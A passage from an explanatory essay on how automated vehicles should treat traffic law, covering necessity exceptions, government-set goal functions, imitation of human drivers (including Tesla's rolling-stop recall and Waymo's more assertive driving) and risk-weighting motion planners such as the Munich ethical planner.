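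D'Amato and colleagues reply on moral grounds that people can rightfully expect a car not to use them as a means to an end. But the swerve doesn't use the driver of the scraped car as a means, because it would save the pedestrian just as well if the next lane were empty. Someone who pushes a bystander in front of a trolley to stop it does need the bystander to be there. D'Amato and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1985 that rights outweigh overall benefit. But in the same paper she accepted that a bystander may turn the trolley towards the one person.

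Their better argument is that drivers who obey the rules and keep a proper distance should be able to trust that a machine won't steer into them because of a stranger's mistake. The outcome of a collision is also uncertain, since a scrape that looks light may send the other car into a barrier. Together these points justify a strong presumption against involving bystanders, but not an absolute ban when one person will almost certainly die and the other faces a moment's hard braking. A developer could keep most of the protection by shrinking the duty of care envelope in an emergency, so that the car could pass close to another vehicle but not touch it.

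### An excuse written in advance

A court considers necessity after the event, usually for a person who had little time to react. A company that adopts Principle 1 writes its excuse for necessity in advance, which changes what counts as a reasonable alternative. A prosecutor could ask the company why it hadn't fitted better brakes, which can't be expected of a frightened driver, or why it let the car pass cyclists at 90 km/h.

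D'Amato and colleagues say that courts should judge programming decisions by the same standard of reasonableness as human actions, and that developers need no new laws. That is optimistic, since the rulings they cite all concern human drivers. But a programmed policy has advantages over a human driver's reflex, because regulators can read it before anyone gets hurt, test whether the car follows it, and demand changes. If a legislature agreed with the four conditions, it could write them into the traffic code as an exception, and companies would no longer have to rely on an excuse.

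### A goal set by government

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, doubt that any list of conditions will be enough, because traffic law relies on human discretion in too many situations to describe in advance. They also don't expect a car to learn the right exceptions from examples, because dangerous situations are rare in the data and a system trained this way can't explain its choices. They propose that governments define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores the car's behaviour. The car would choose the action that scores highest.

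Each country would set its own values after public consultation, test them in simulation and revise them as evidence came in. Manufacturers could still make their cars sporty or comfortable within those limits, but owners couldn't change the function. The proposal therefore excludes the "ethical knob" that other researchers have suggested, which would let passengers choose how much to favour their own safety over other people's.

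The function needn't produce the harm-minimising car that Gerdes rejects, because Reed and colleagues want it to score the action itself and the people involved, as well as the result. A government could give any swerve towards a bystander an enormous penalty and get something close to Principle 0. The main differences are that elected ministers would choose the values and that the car could break a rule to lower the overall risk even when no collision was imminent. Reed and colleagues haven't written such a function, and they complain that ethicists, lawyers and legislators haven't either.

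The two test cases, speeding and mounting the pavement, come from the Law Commissions' first consultation on automated vehicles, which had 178 respondents. Some said that a self-driving car should never speed, because limits reflect the physics of crashes and any tolerance would become the new limit. They also saw existing tolerances as a leftover from inaccurate speedometers and human inattention, which don't justify speeding by a machine.

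Others would allow speeding briefly, for at most 5 or 10 seconds, to finish overtaking or to slow down smoothly when the limit drops. Suppose a car overtaking a lorry at 20 m/s must gain another 30 metres on it before pulling in. At a limit of 25 m/s this takes 6 seconds, so an oncoming car also travelling at 25 m/s must be at least 300 metres away. If the overtaking car speeds up to 28 m/s, it needs under 4 seconds, and 200 metres is enough. Opponents replied that a car that needs to speed to finish overtaking shouldn't have started, or should drop back. Some respondents also wanted cars to match the speed of surrounding traffic, so that frustrated drivers wouldn't make dangerous attempts to pass. Nobody wanted them to go much faster than the limit or to speed because a passenger asked.

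On mounting the pavement, support depended on the purpose:

| Reason for mounting the pavement | Respondents in favour |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision | A majority, as a last resort |
| Letting an emergency vehicle pass | A small majority, at low speed |
| Keeping traffic moving | About a third |

A minority opposed mounting the kerb in every case because it could endanger people who might not get out of the way, such as children and people with impaired sight. British law already has an exception for driving off the road to save life, put out a fire or meet "any other like emergency", but the Law Commissions found very little case law on what it covers. The Highway Code advises drivers not to mount the kerb for an ambulance.

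Under the Ford and Stanford principles, a car could mount an empty pavement to avoid a collision, but not to let an ambulance past, because no collision is imminent and the person in danger is in the ambulance. A goal function could let the car make way, depending on how the government valued the patient's time against the risk to pedestrians. This is an advantage of the goal function, though a legislator could get the same result by adding an explicit exception for ambulances to the law.

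### What the public would put in it

To find out what people would want from such a function, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, ran an online survey and two workshops in London about a self-driving bus. They analysed 1,502 survey responses, mostly from people they had recruited through Facebook. Respondents rated statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree):

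| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The bus should not break the rules to avoid holding up traffic, for example by crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist at 14 mph | 7.68 |
| The bus should break the rules to avoid a collision, for example by swerving across double white lines to avoid a pedestrian | 7.32 |

The 15 workshop participants, by contrast, strongly suggested that the bus must always obey the rules. Reed and colleagues call this an intriguing inconsistency and want more research on it.

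Part of the difference between the workshop and survey answers probably comes from the questions. In one workshop exercise, a bus running late for the theatre edged into oncoming traffic to save time. Survey respondents didn't want rule-breaking to save time either. But most people in the second workshop didn't want the bus to cross a red light to let an ambulance through, while survey respondents tended to favour breaking the rules for one. One workshop participant who thought the bus shouldn't break the law still wondered what it would do at a traffic light stuck on red.

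Together, the two survey answers come close to Principles 1 and 2A, under which the car obeys a rule when doing so causes delay and breaks it when the alternative is a collision. The answers conflict with the view of the experts who wanted the car to cross a solid line to pass the slow cyclist. The public in this survey is more law-abiding than the experts, although neither group is a representative sample.

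### Scoring everyone's reasons

Suryana and colleagues' interviews with those experts show why a goal function for everyday driving would be hard to write. The experts' reasons also included fairness, local driving customs and environmental responsibility, and they disagreed about what was safe. One saw overtaking as the risky manoeuvre, while another thought that holding up traffic created risk, so agreeing that safety comes first didn't settle what the car should do.

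Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turned the concerns of three people into a formula. In their simulation, a cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car close behind for long. Each path gets a score:

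S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

F₁, F₂ and F₃ measure how well the path satisfies the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist, averaged over its duration. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each person counts. B is a balance factor that equals 1 when the weights are equal and falls to zero if anyone's weight is zero.

The researchers compared following the cyclist with overtaking at a small, medium or large distance. With equal weights, following scored worst and the closest pass scored best. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which option scored best. Giving the policymaker more weight favoured following, while giving the cyclist more weight favoured the widest pass.

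Oddly, treating everyone equally leads to the pass with the least room for the cyclist, apparently because of how the scores are calculated. At any moment, the cyclist's score falls by about 18% for each metre that the car is too close, and the driver's score falls by the same amount for each second of following beyond the driver's patience. With equal weights, a metre of the cyclist's safety margin is therefore worth about as much as a second of the driver's time. Averaging over time makes this worse, because a close pass is much shorter than a long spell of following.

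The balance factor can't correct this because it depends only on the weights. It multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. Suryana and colleagues present the method as a way to examine a planner's choices, not as an endorsement of crossing the line, and it does let a regulator see the trade-off. A developer who wanted to use it for driving could first rule out any path that doesn't leave the cyclist a minimum gap, as in a rulebook, and score only the rest.

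## Copying how people actually drive

Rules, safe distances and goal functions all require somebody to write down the standard. Imitation learning avoids much of that work by training a neural network on recordings of people driving. The network can learn skills that nobody has managed to put in a formula, such as how far to edge out at a blind junction, but it also learns whatever the drivers did wrong.

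### What the network learns

In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the training data are pairs. Each pair combines what the sensors recorded at one moment, s, with what the human driver did next, a. The network π takes s and produces an action of its own, and training adjusts the network to make the total error as small as possible:

error = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

This formula includes no measure of safety or legality. Braking smoothly for a pedestrian and rolling through a stop sign both count as actions to match if a human driver did them.

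Suppose that 80 of 100 recorded drivers roll past a stop sign at 2 m/s and the other 20 stop. A network trained with this formula will learn a speed near the average, 1.6 m/s, which none of the drivers chose. Other networks learn how likely each action is. If the car then takes the most likely action, it rolls through every time, so all the cars do what only 80% of drivers did. If it picks at random according to those probabilities, it stops one time in five, with no legally valid reason for stopping some times and not others.

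Copying also has a technical weakness, so even a car that mostly imitates people needs someone to specify what counts as bad driving. Small errors take the car into positions that good drivers rarely get into, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, who worked at Waymo, found in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough. They added artificial examples that started with the car off course, and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

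Developers also have to choose whom to copy. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Tesla had staff grade video from customers' cars, and Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. Uber passengers reward a smooth, prompt ride, and probably few would take off a star for a rolling stop. The British draft principles ask for data representing drivers who obey traffic rules, which would lead to a different selection of drivers.

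### Seven conditions for a rolling stop

The best-known case of a car copying a bad habit came from deliberate design. In October 2020, Tesla gave some of the customers testing its Full Self-Driving Beta software a function called "rolling stop". It applied at all-way stops, which are junctions where every approach has a stop sign. As Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) explains, the car would go through without stopping if it met seven conditions:

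1. The driver had enabled the function.
2. The junction was an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop. The driver had to choose "Assertive" mode over "Chill" or "Average" to enable the function, according to Motor Authority.

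This is more careful than the way many people roll through stop signs. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop from 5.6 mph in about 2 metres. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, met the company twice in January 2022 to discuss it, and Tesla then agreed to a recall. A software update disabled the function on 53,822 cars.

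Human drivers seem to rarely stop fully at stop signs. According to Isaacson's book, more than 95% creep through them, though that figure is not a published traffic count. In the German junction recordings, at least a fifth of the drivers who reached a stop sign broke a strict version of the rule.

According to Insurance Journal (2022), Musk wrote on Twitter that there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. He didn't rely on common practice as a defense. NHTSA responded that federal law prohibits selling vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable safety risk, including unsafe designs a manufacturer has chosen on purpose. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA described the consequence only as a higher risk from failing to stop.

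On this reasoning, common practice is no defence. The regulator compared a Tesla that rolls through a stop sign with the same Tesla stopping, rather than with how most people drive, and stopping is safer. People who roll through are also breaking the law. They mostly get away with it because nobody is watching, and a manufacturer can't use that to defend a product.

Three of the conditions depend on the car's own perception, so if the software misses a cyclist, the car will roll through when it should stop. A compulsory stop gives the sensors another chance to detect the cyclist and gives the cyclist a moment to get clear.

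In February 2023, NHTSA pressed Tesla into a much larger recall, of 362,758 cars. The faults again included failing to stop completely, as well as not always following speed limits, according to Fortune (2023). Tesla could remove the original rolling stop by switching off one function. If a network has learned rolling stops from recordings, engineers have no list of conditions to delete and must retrain it to stop fully.

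### How fast is normal?

Speeding is at least as well established as the rolling stop. More than a fifth of the vehicles in the German motorway recordings exceeded the limit. An older edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* manual let the owner set a percentage by which the car could exceed the limit when it had to "match the flow of traffic". In October 2025, version 14 of the software replaced that number with fixed profiles. The later edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes five:

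| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Below the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At "normal speed", adjusted to surrounding traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more lane changes still |

Among Tesla's speed profiles, only Sloth's definition mentions the speed limit. Standard sets its speed partly by how fast other drivers are going. In release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, Tesla warns that the chosen speed may differ from the limit and says the driver is responsible for the car's speed at all times.

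One Tesla driver, writing for Electrek (2026), complained about losing the old setting because he wanted to choose how far over the limit his car drove. He didn't object to the speeding itself, writing that "nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone" while the traffic does 60.

NHTSA asked Tesla about its "Mad Max" driver assistance mode within weeks, after drivers reported that it exceeded speed limits. In the agency's view, full responsibility for the driving stays with the person in the driver's seat (Reuters, *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*, 2025). Earlier that month, it had opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas over other traffic violations, with 58 reports to review (Carrier Management, 2025). By December, it had 62 complaints, 14 reports under its crash-reporting order and four media reports (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*,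 2025).

Most of the alleged violations look more like mistakes in reading the road than customs among drivers. They include going through red lights, entering the opposing lanes and driving straight on from turn-only lanes, which few drivers would defend. The letter also asks Tesla to list every warning the car gives when it is about to do something that may break the law, and to say how quickly each one comes. That fits the agency's view that a supervising human is there to intervene.

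A driverless taxi has no human driver to hold responsible. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency counts about 1,000 vehicles and four incidents, none of them a crash, and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. The evidence is thin, but if the allegation holds up, Tesla can't pass the responsibility to a customer who chose the wrong profile.

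American regulators usually examine these design choices only after the cars are on the road. When videos of Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin circulated in June 2025, NHTSA said that it doesn't approve new vehicle systems in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards (statement quoted in Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis*, 2025).

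### Waymo stops being polite

For years, people mocked Waymo's cars for their caution. A Waymo that reached a stop sign at the same time as another car would let the other car go first. One regular passenger told the Wall Street Journal that her Waymo had sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that the company has since tried to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the company could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change.

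As a second reason, his colleague David Margines said Waymo had expected a trade-off between obeying every law and getting passengers to their destination in reasonable time, but found that an assertive driver is also "more predictable" and blends in (Highways News, *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle).

Some of the new behaviour bends rules. SFist (2025) describes a Waymo starting to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly reached the other side. Waymos also now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. Ludwick justifies this by saying that rules can conflict, since drivers shouldn't cross the line but shouldn't obstruct traffic either, and that a human would go round. The Ford and Stanford principles allow the manoeuvre only if the traffic code has an exception that covers the truck. Waymo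 relies partly on what human drivers do, which would also justify passing the slow cyclist.

Other incidents are harder to interpret. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. An outsider can't tell whether the car missed the sign or was following a policy of assertive driving. One resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, though Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. The timidity hasn't gone away either. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), readers still described cars freezing at minor obstacles and causing jams.

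### Should a car follow custom?

Margines's argument from predictability is a good one. Drivers plan around what other cars usually do, and they leave too little room for surprises. A driver who follows one second behind another car and takes 1.6 seconds to respond, which British courts consider reasonable, will hit that car if it stops unexpectedly, even when both brake equally hard. In 2015, Richtel and Dougherty reported in the New York Times that a car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had slowed for a pedestrian at a crosswalk and a human driver had run into the back of it. One crash doesn't show that a more typical driving style would reduce rear-end collisions overall, but the mechanism is plausible.

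A car that won't go round a stopped delivery truck also holds up everyone behind it, and some of those drivers will do something more dangerous to get past.

But predictability doesn't justify every custom. A car doing 60 km/h in a 50 zone is easy for the driver behind to predict, but it needs 44% more distance to brake for a child than it would at 50. A self-driving car can also become predictable by keeping to the rules. Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco pedestrian whom Bindley interviewed, was "taken off guard" when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had cleared its bonnet. Plenty of human drivers do the same, but he had learned to expect something else from a Waymo.

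Designers can also make mistakes by following the flow argument. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), which covers cars that moved off too early near stopped school buses, mentions features meant to avoid impeding buses.

A copied habit is worse when thousands of cars share it. If each of the 53,822 recalled Teslas had rolled through one junction a day, together they would have done so nearly 20 million times a year. If they had failed to see a cyclist at one in a million of those junctions, they would have missed about 20 cyclists a year.

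Copying human drivers also weakens the law's power to change how people drive, a power that D'Amato and colleagues cited as one reason for strict obedience. If a legislature lowered a speed limit, a car that matches surrounding traffic would slow down only when the human drivers did. As these cars become more common, they will increasingly match one another's speed.

Driving habits can change quickly with deliberate effort. Each year, staff from the Japan Automobile Federation, a motoring organisation, try to cross the road at crossings without traffic lights. In 2018, only 8.6% of drivers stopped for them, so a network trained on that year's traffic would have learned to drive past. By 2024, 53% of drivers stopped, although the law had required them to do so throughout.

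Copying human drivers is most useful where the traffic code leaves a choice open, such as how briskly to pull away or when to start slowing so that others can see it. Where the code is explicit, it is better to ask for a change in the rule, as D'Amato and colleagues recommend. Tesla could have offered its fifteen months of rolling stops as evidence for such a change.

### Waving, inching and taking turns

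Traffic codes don't cover much of what drivers do for one another. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, calls driving a social behaviour. People wave each other through junctions, drive near the edge of a lane to show they want to merge, and look at each other's faces to judge who is paying attention. When traffic lights fail, they work out an order among themselves and nod to show whose turn it is.

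At an all-way stop, the usual rule is that whoever arrives first goes first, and drivers settle near-ties by inching forward. Richtel and Dougherty describe a Google car in 2009 that obeyed the rule but could not get through, because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely and they never did. By late 2025, according to Bindley, a Waymo at a four-way stop was setting off alongside the car next to it to avoid waiting for its own turn.

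A driverless car can't make eye contact, and a San Francisco resident complained to Fortune (2023) that "you can't know that they see you". Eye contact may matter less than people think. For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2021), Lee, Madigan and colleagues watched 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in three European countries. Drivers and pedestrians rarely used gestures, horns or flashed headlights. Pedestrians questioned afterwards said they had relied mainly on how the vehicle moved.

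A self-driving car can show that it is giving way by slowing early, but pedestrians also take a rolling start at a crosswalk as a signal to hurry up, whether or not the engineers intended that.

Explicit signals are rare, but drivers must obey some of them, such as a police officer's hand directions. In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026)). One concerned police and other officials directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). A human driver would assume the officer was still there. Waymo had finished updating the software before it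 filed the recall.

The other recall has no such fix yet. Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes in 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November, without any collisions. In another episode, a Waymo met a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, and tried to pass it on the shoulder. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. Hogan recalls that he had never heard of a rolling roadblock when he first met one, but he slowed down because he could tell that a police car swerving with its lights on meant he shouldn't overtake. Imitation learning needs recordings of such scenes, which are scarce. It also has trouble making the kind of guess Hogan made about what the police wanted.

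### Can people tell the difference?

One test of whether a car drives like a human is whether people can tell the difference. *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol* (Tang, Zillmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, which often had people watch a video or ride as a passenger. Those observers frequently noticed little difference. People who interacted with the other car in a simulator could detect subtle differences.

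Tang and colleagues linked two driving simulators in Munich and had 30 drivers share a motorway with a pink car. Sometimes a person in another room drove the pink car, and sometimes a computer model from the EU project i4Driving did. The drivers met it as it joined from a slip road, overtook a lorry, and swapped lanes with them before a fork. The researchers told the drivers that software controlled every other car, then asked them to rate how realistic the pink one had been from 1 to 7.

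If scores above 4 count as "human", scores below 4 count as "machine" and the 4s are left out, the drivers were right 67% of the time. They recognised the person in 68 of 79 ratings and mistook the model for a human in 40 of 77. (The published table has its labels swapped, which would give the person 108 ratings out of a possible 90.) The drivers did better than chance and rated the model clearly less realistic and less predictable than the person, so Tang and colleagues are generous to the model when they conclude that participants couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

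The participants' running comments show which behavior revealed that a machine was driving the pink car. Half of them saw the car fail to merge and either continue along the shoulder or vanish, partly because of a technical fault. Sixteen said it cut them off sharply. The model's settings represented an average driver, and Tang and colleagues suspect that this is why it seemed too aggressive. If so, people may object to average driving when they think a machine is doing it.

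Passing such a test wouldn't make a car safe, because humans also drive dangerously, for example when drunk. The test is more useful for checking the simulated traffic in which developers try out their software, which is what i4Driving is for.

### Customs that stop at the border

Some road habits are similar across countries, while others differ widely. Lee and colleagues found explicit signals rare at all their sites, and Esterle and colleagues found that drivers in Germany and China left too little room behind them in about the same share of lane changes. But in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017) found that about 42% of the pedestrians they observed in France crossed on red, against 2% in Japan. A car that assumes pedestrians will wait at a red light would therefore be wrong far more often in France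 than in Japan.

Driving customs can differ as much within a country, so a single description of a country's driving can fit its regions poorly. In the 2018 Japanese crossing survey, almost 59% of drivers stopped in Nagano prefecture and fewer than 1% in Tochigi, though the same national law applies in both.

Tesla tried moving a system between countries in February 2025, when it released software for driving on city streets in China. Musk had told investors the month before that China wouldn't let the company export video from its cars there, and that the American government wouldn't let it train the software in China. Tesla had therefore used internet videos of Chinese streets, along with simulation. He said bus lanes were one of the biggest difficulties, because they are open to cars only at set hours and cameras issue fines automatically. After the release, Chinese owners reported that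 their cars strayed into bus and cycle lanes, and some were fined. The general skills of steering and avoiding other vehicles seem to have transferred better than the local rules, which drivers learn partly through signs and fines.

European researchers are trying to describe local driving explicitly. *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, sets out one method. Researchers first identify what people in a place expect of drivers, such as obeying the rules, fairness, politeness and short journeys. They write each expectation as a mathematical condition, rank the conditions and find the range of values that competent local drivers stay within. Developers could use the result to assess a self-driving car, or to select the competent driving from a set of recordings before training a network on it. Selecting recordings this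 way would address the main fault of plain imitation, which is that it copies incompetent drivers along with competent ones.

Another EU project, BERTHA, has built models of human drivers and put them in an open-source repository for use in testing, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026). Because the models are meant to represent the diversity of human driving, they are better suited to simulating the traffic around a self-driving car than to controlling the car itself.

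TNO's method still needs someone to rank the expectations, and TNO says their importance varies with local drivers' preferences. If those drivers care more about short journeys than about the speed limit, speeding will count as competent driving in a model based on their preferences. Pedestrians in the same town might rank the two differently, but the method doesn't include their preferences.

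## Dividing risk when someone may be hurt

Suppose a self-driving car has a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the risk to the cyclist, while moving left increases the risk to the car's passengers because the lorry is much heavier than the car. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses this case to show that a car divides risk among people even when nobody is about to crash.

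Human standards offer little guidance here. Either position is legal if the car stays in its lane and leaves the cyclist a reasonable gap, and a careful driver might choose either. Human drivers choose by habit. A planner that compares paths by risk must estimate the risk to each person, and its designers need a rule for weighing one person's risk against the other's.

### Three paths past a pedestrian

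Engineers commonly define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. On a severity scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible injury), a 5% chance of a collision with severity 0.8 is a risk of 0.04. The planner calculates this number for each person on each path. Suppose it has three ways to pass a pedestrian who may step into the road, with risks much higher than in normal driving:

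| Path | Pedestrian's risk | Occupant's risk | Total | Higher of the two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0 |

A planner that minimises total risk picks path A, which leaves the pedestrian with four times the occupant's risk. One that protects whoever is worst off picks B, which, compared with A, lowers the pedestrian's risk by 0.01 but raises the occupant's by 0.015. One that equalises risk picks C, although both people would be safer on B. Philosophers call this problem levelling down.

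### The Munich planner

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich built a planner that combines these ideas and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) explains how it works. The software generates many possible paths, and a neural network predicts where other road users may be at each moment. The software then uses these predictions to calculate the probability of a collision.

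To estimate severity, it first works out how much a collision would change each party's speed. For road user A, hit by road user B, the change is:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s runs into the back of a cyclist who is travelling at 4 m/s and weighs 100 kg with the bicycle. The square root gives their relative speed, 6 m/s. The cyclist's speed changes by 5.6 m/s and the car's by 0.4 m/s. A second formula, which the researchers fitted to American crash records, converts the speed change and the area of impact into a probability of serious injury. It has one version for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The planner uses that probability as its severity score and ignores damage to property.

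Each person's risk on a path is the highest value that probability times severity reaches at any moment. The planner then applies five principles:

1. **Maximum acceptable risk.** It rejects any path above a set limit if another path stays below it. If passing a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car stays behind.
2. **Overall risk.** It prefers a lower average risk across everyone involved.
3. **Equality.** It prefers smaller differences between people's risks.
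4. **Priority for the worst-off.** It prefers a path on which the most severe possible injury is milder, however unlikely that injury is.
5. **Responsibility.** It gives less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.

The limit works like a soft constraint. The other four principles are weighted terms in a cost function, alongside comfort and progress. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner chooses among them by risk alone.

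Geisslinger and colleagues included responsibility partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping into the road just because they know the car will stop. The discount for responsibility can never reach 100%, since the car would then ignore the person's risk in the overall total. It applies only to that total, so the equality and worst-off terms still protect someone who broke a rule. For drivers of motor vehicles, risk is always discounted slightly because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. But Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. Like the blame test in RSS, the discount could also count against a five-year-old.

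### Whose weights, and what they changed

The researchers first gave the principles equal weights as an example and left the real values to public debate. For his dissertation, Geisslinger then surveyed people online. Each of nine questions asked them to choose between two options, with different probabilities and severities of injury for two unnamed people. From 247 usable responses, he calculated average weights of 53.5% for overall risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality. Most participants were men in their twenties and most were German, so these weights are far from a social consensus.

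With these weights, path B scores best in the pedestrian example if "worst-off" means the person with the highest risk. B scores 0.026, while A and C both score about 0.031. Path A would score best only if overall risk had more than 80% of the weight.

Geisslinger ran the planner with the survey weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. He compared it with a "selfish" planner that considered only the car's own risk, a baseline that ignored risk, and planners that followed a single principle. The table adds up the severity of all the resulting injuries:

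| Planner | The car itself | All other road users | Of these, vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Overall risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

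Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner nearly halved the baseline's total. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one cut harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, by more than half but raised harm to the car's occupants by about 6%. Harm to people in other vehicles, calculated by subtracting harm to the vulnerable group from harm to everyone outside the car, also rose, from 3.16 to 4.23.

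The figures give less support to combining principles. Minimising overall risk alone did slightly better than the combination for occupants, for other road users as a whole and in total, and only slightly worse for vulnerable road users. Protecting the worst-off alone harmed vulnerable road users more than the selfish planner did. That principle ignores probability, so following it can mean accepting a likely injury to avoid an unlikely one that is slightly more severe. The case for combining principles therefore depends mostly on avoiding lopsided choices in particular situations, such as path A.

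The simulations were also limited because the other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so some of them drove into it when a real driver would have braked. For the same reason, the researchers couldn't test the responsibility principle. When TUM (2023) announced the work, it planned to test the software on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR.

Geisslinger saw hardly any difference between the selfish and combined planners' paths in a single scenario, although the injuries differed over 2,000 scenarios. An examiner riding in the car therefore probably couldn't tell whether its maker had favoured the passengers. To find out, a regulator would have to inspect the cost function or test it across many simulated scenarios.

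### Critics and a second point of view

Kirchmair and Paulo soon published a comment on the planner, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, critics in the debate argue that some of the principles have been taken out of context and can directly oppose one another. Suryana and colleagues report a related complaint that it is unclear how designers of ethical planners select principles and resolve conflicts between them.

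The planner's worst-off principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's prospects over a lifetime. It is much less obvious that it should govern a half-second choice between two possible collisions. When principles conflict, a weighted sum always produces an answer, but the weights don't explain why a person should accept more risk for the sake of equality. The Munich researchers can reply that people can at least inspect their weights, which they can't do with a human driver's reflexes.

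Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection that the planner calculates everyone's risk from the car's information. When the car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in ahead, the planner may rate the manoeuvre as safe because it has the car's planned path, but the other driver does not know the manoeuvre is coming. Tolksdorf and colleagues' own planner therefore estimates each risk twice, once with the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once with the other road user's uncertainty about the car.

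Of three versions tested in 683 simulated scenarios, the one that balanced the car's point of view with that of other road users exposed the car to 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than the version that considered only the car's view, but it reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The version that considered only the others' view did worst overall because it put the car in too much danger. In one merging example, the balanced version entered a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements and waited for a wider one when they couldn't.

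This behaviour is sensible and close to what a considerate driver does. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since models of how other people see a self-driving car are still at an early stage. They also measured success with the same risk scores the planner minimised, so the percentages don't show how many injuries the planner would prevent.

Other designers avoid weights by ranking road users. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes an earlier planner that reduces each road user's collision risk in order of priority. This has the same drawback as a strictly ranked rulebook, since a tiny gain for someone ranked higher outweighs a large loss for someone ranked lower.

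### Claims instead of totals

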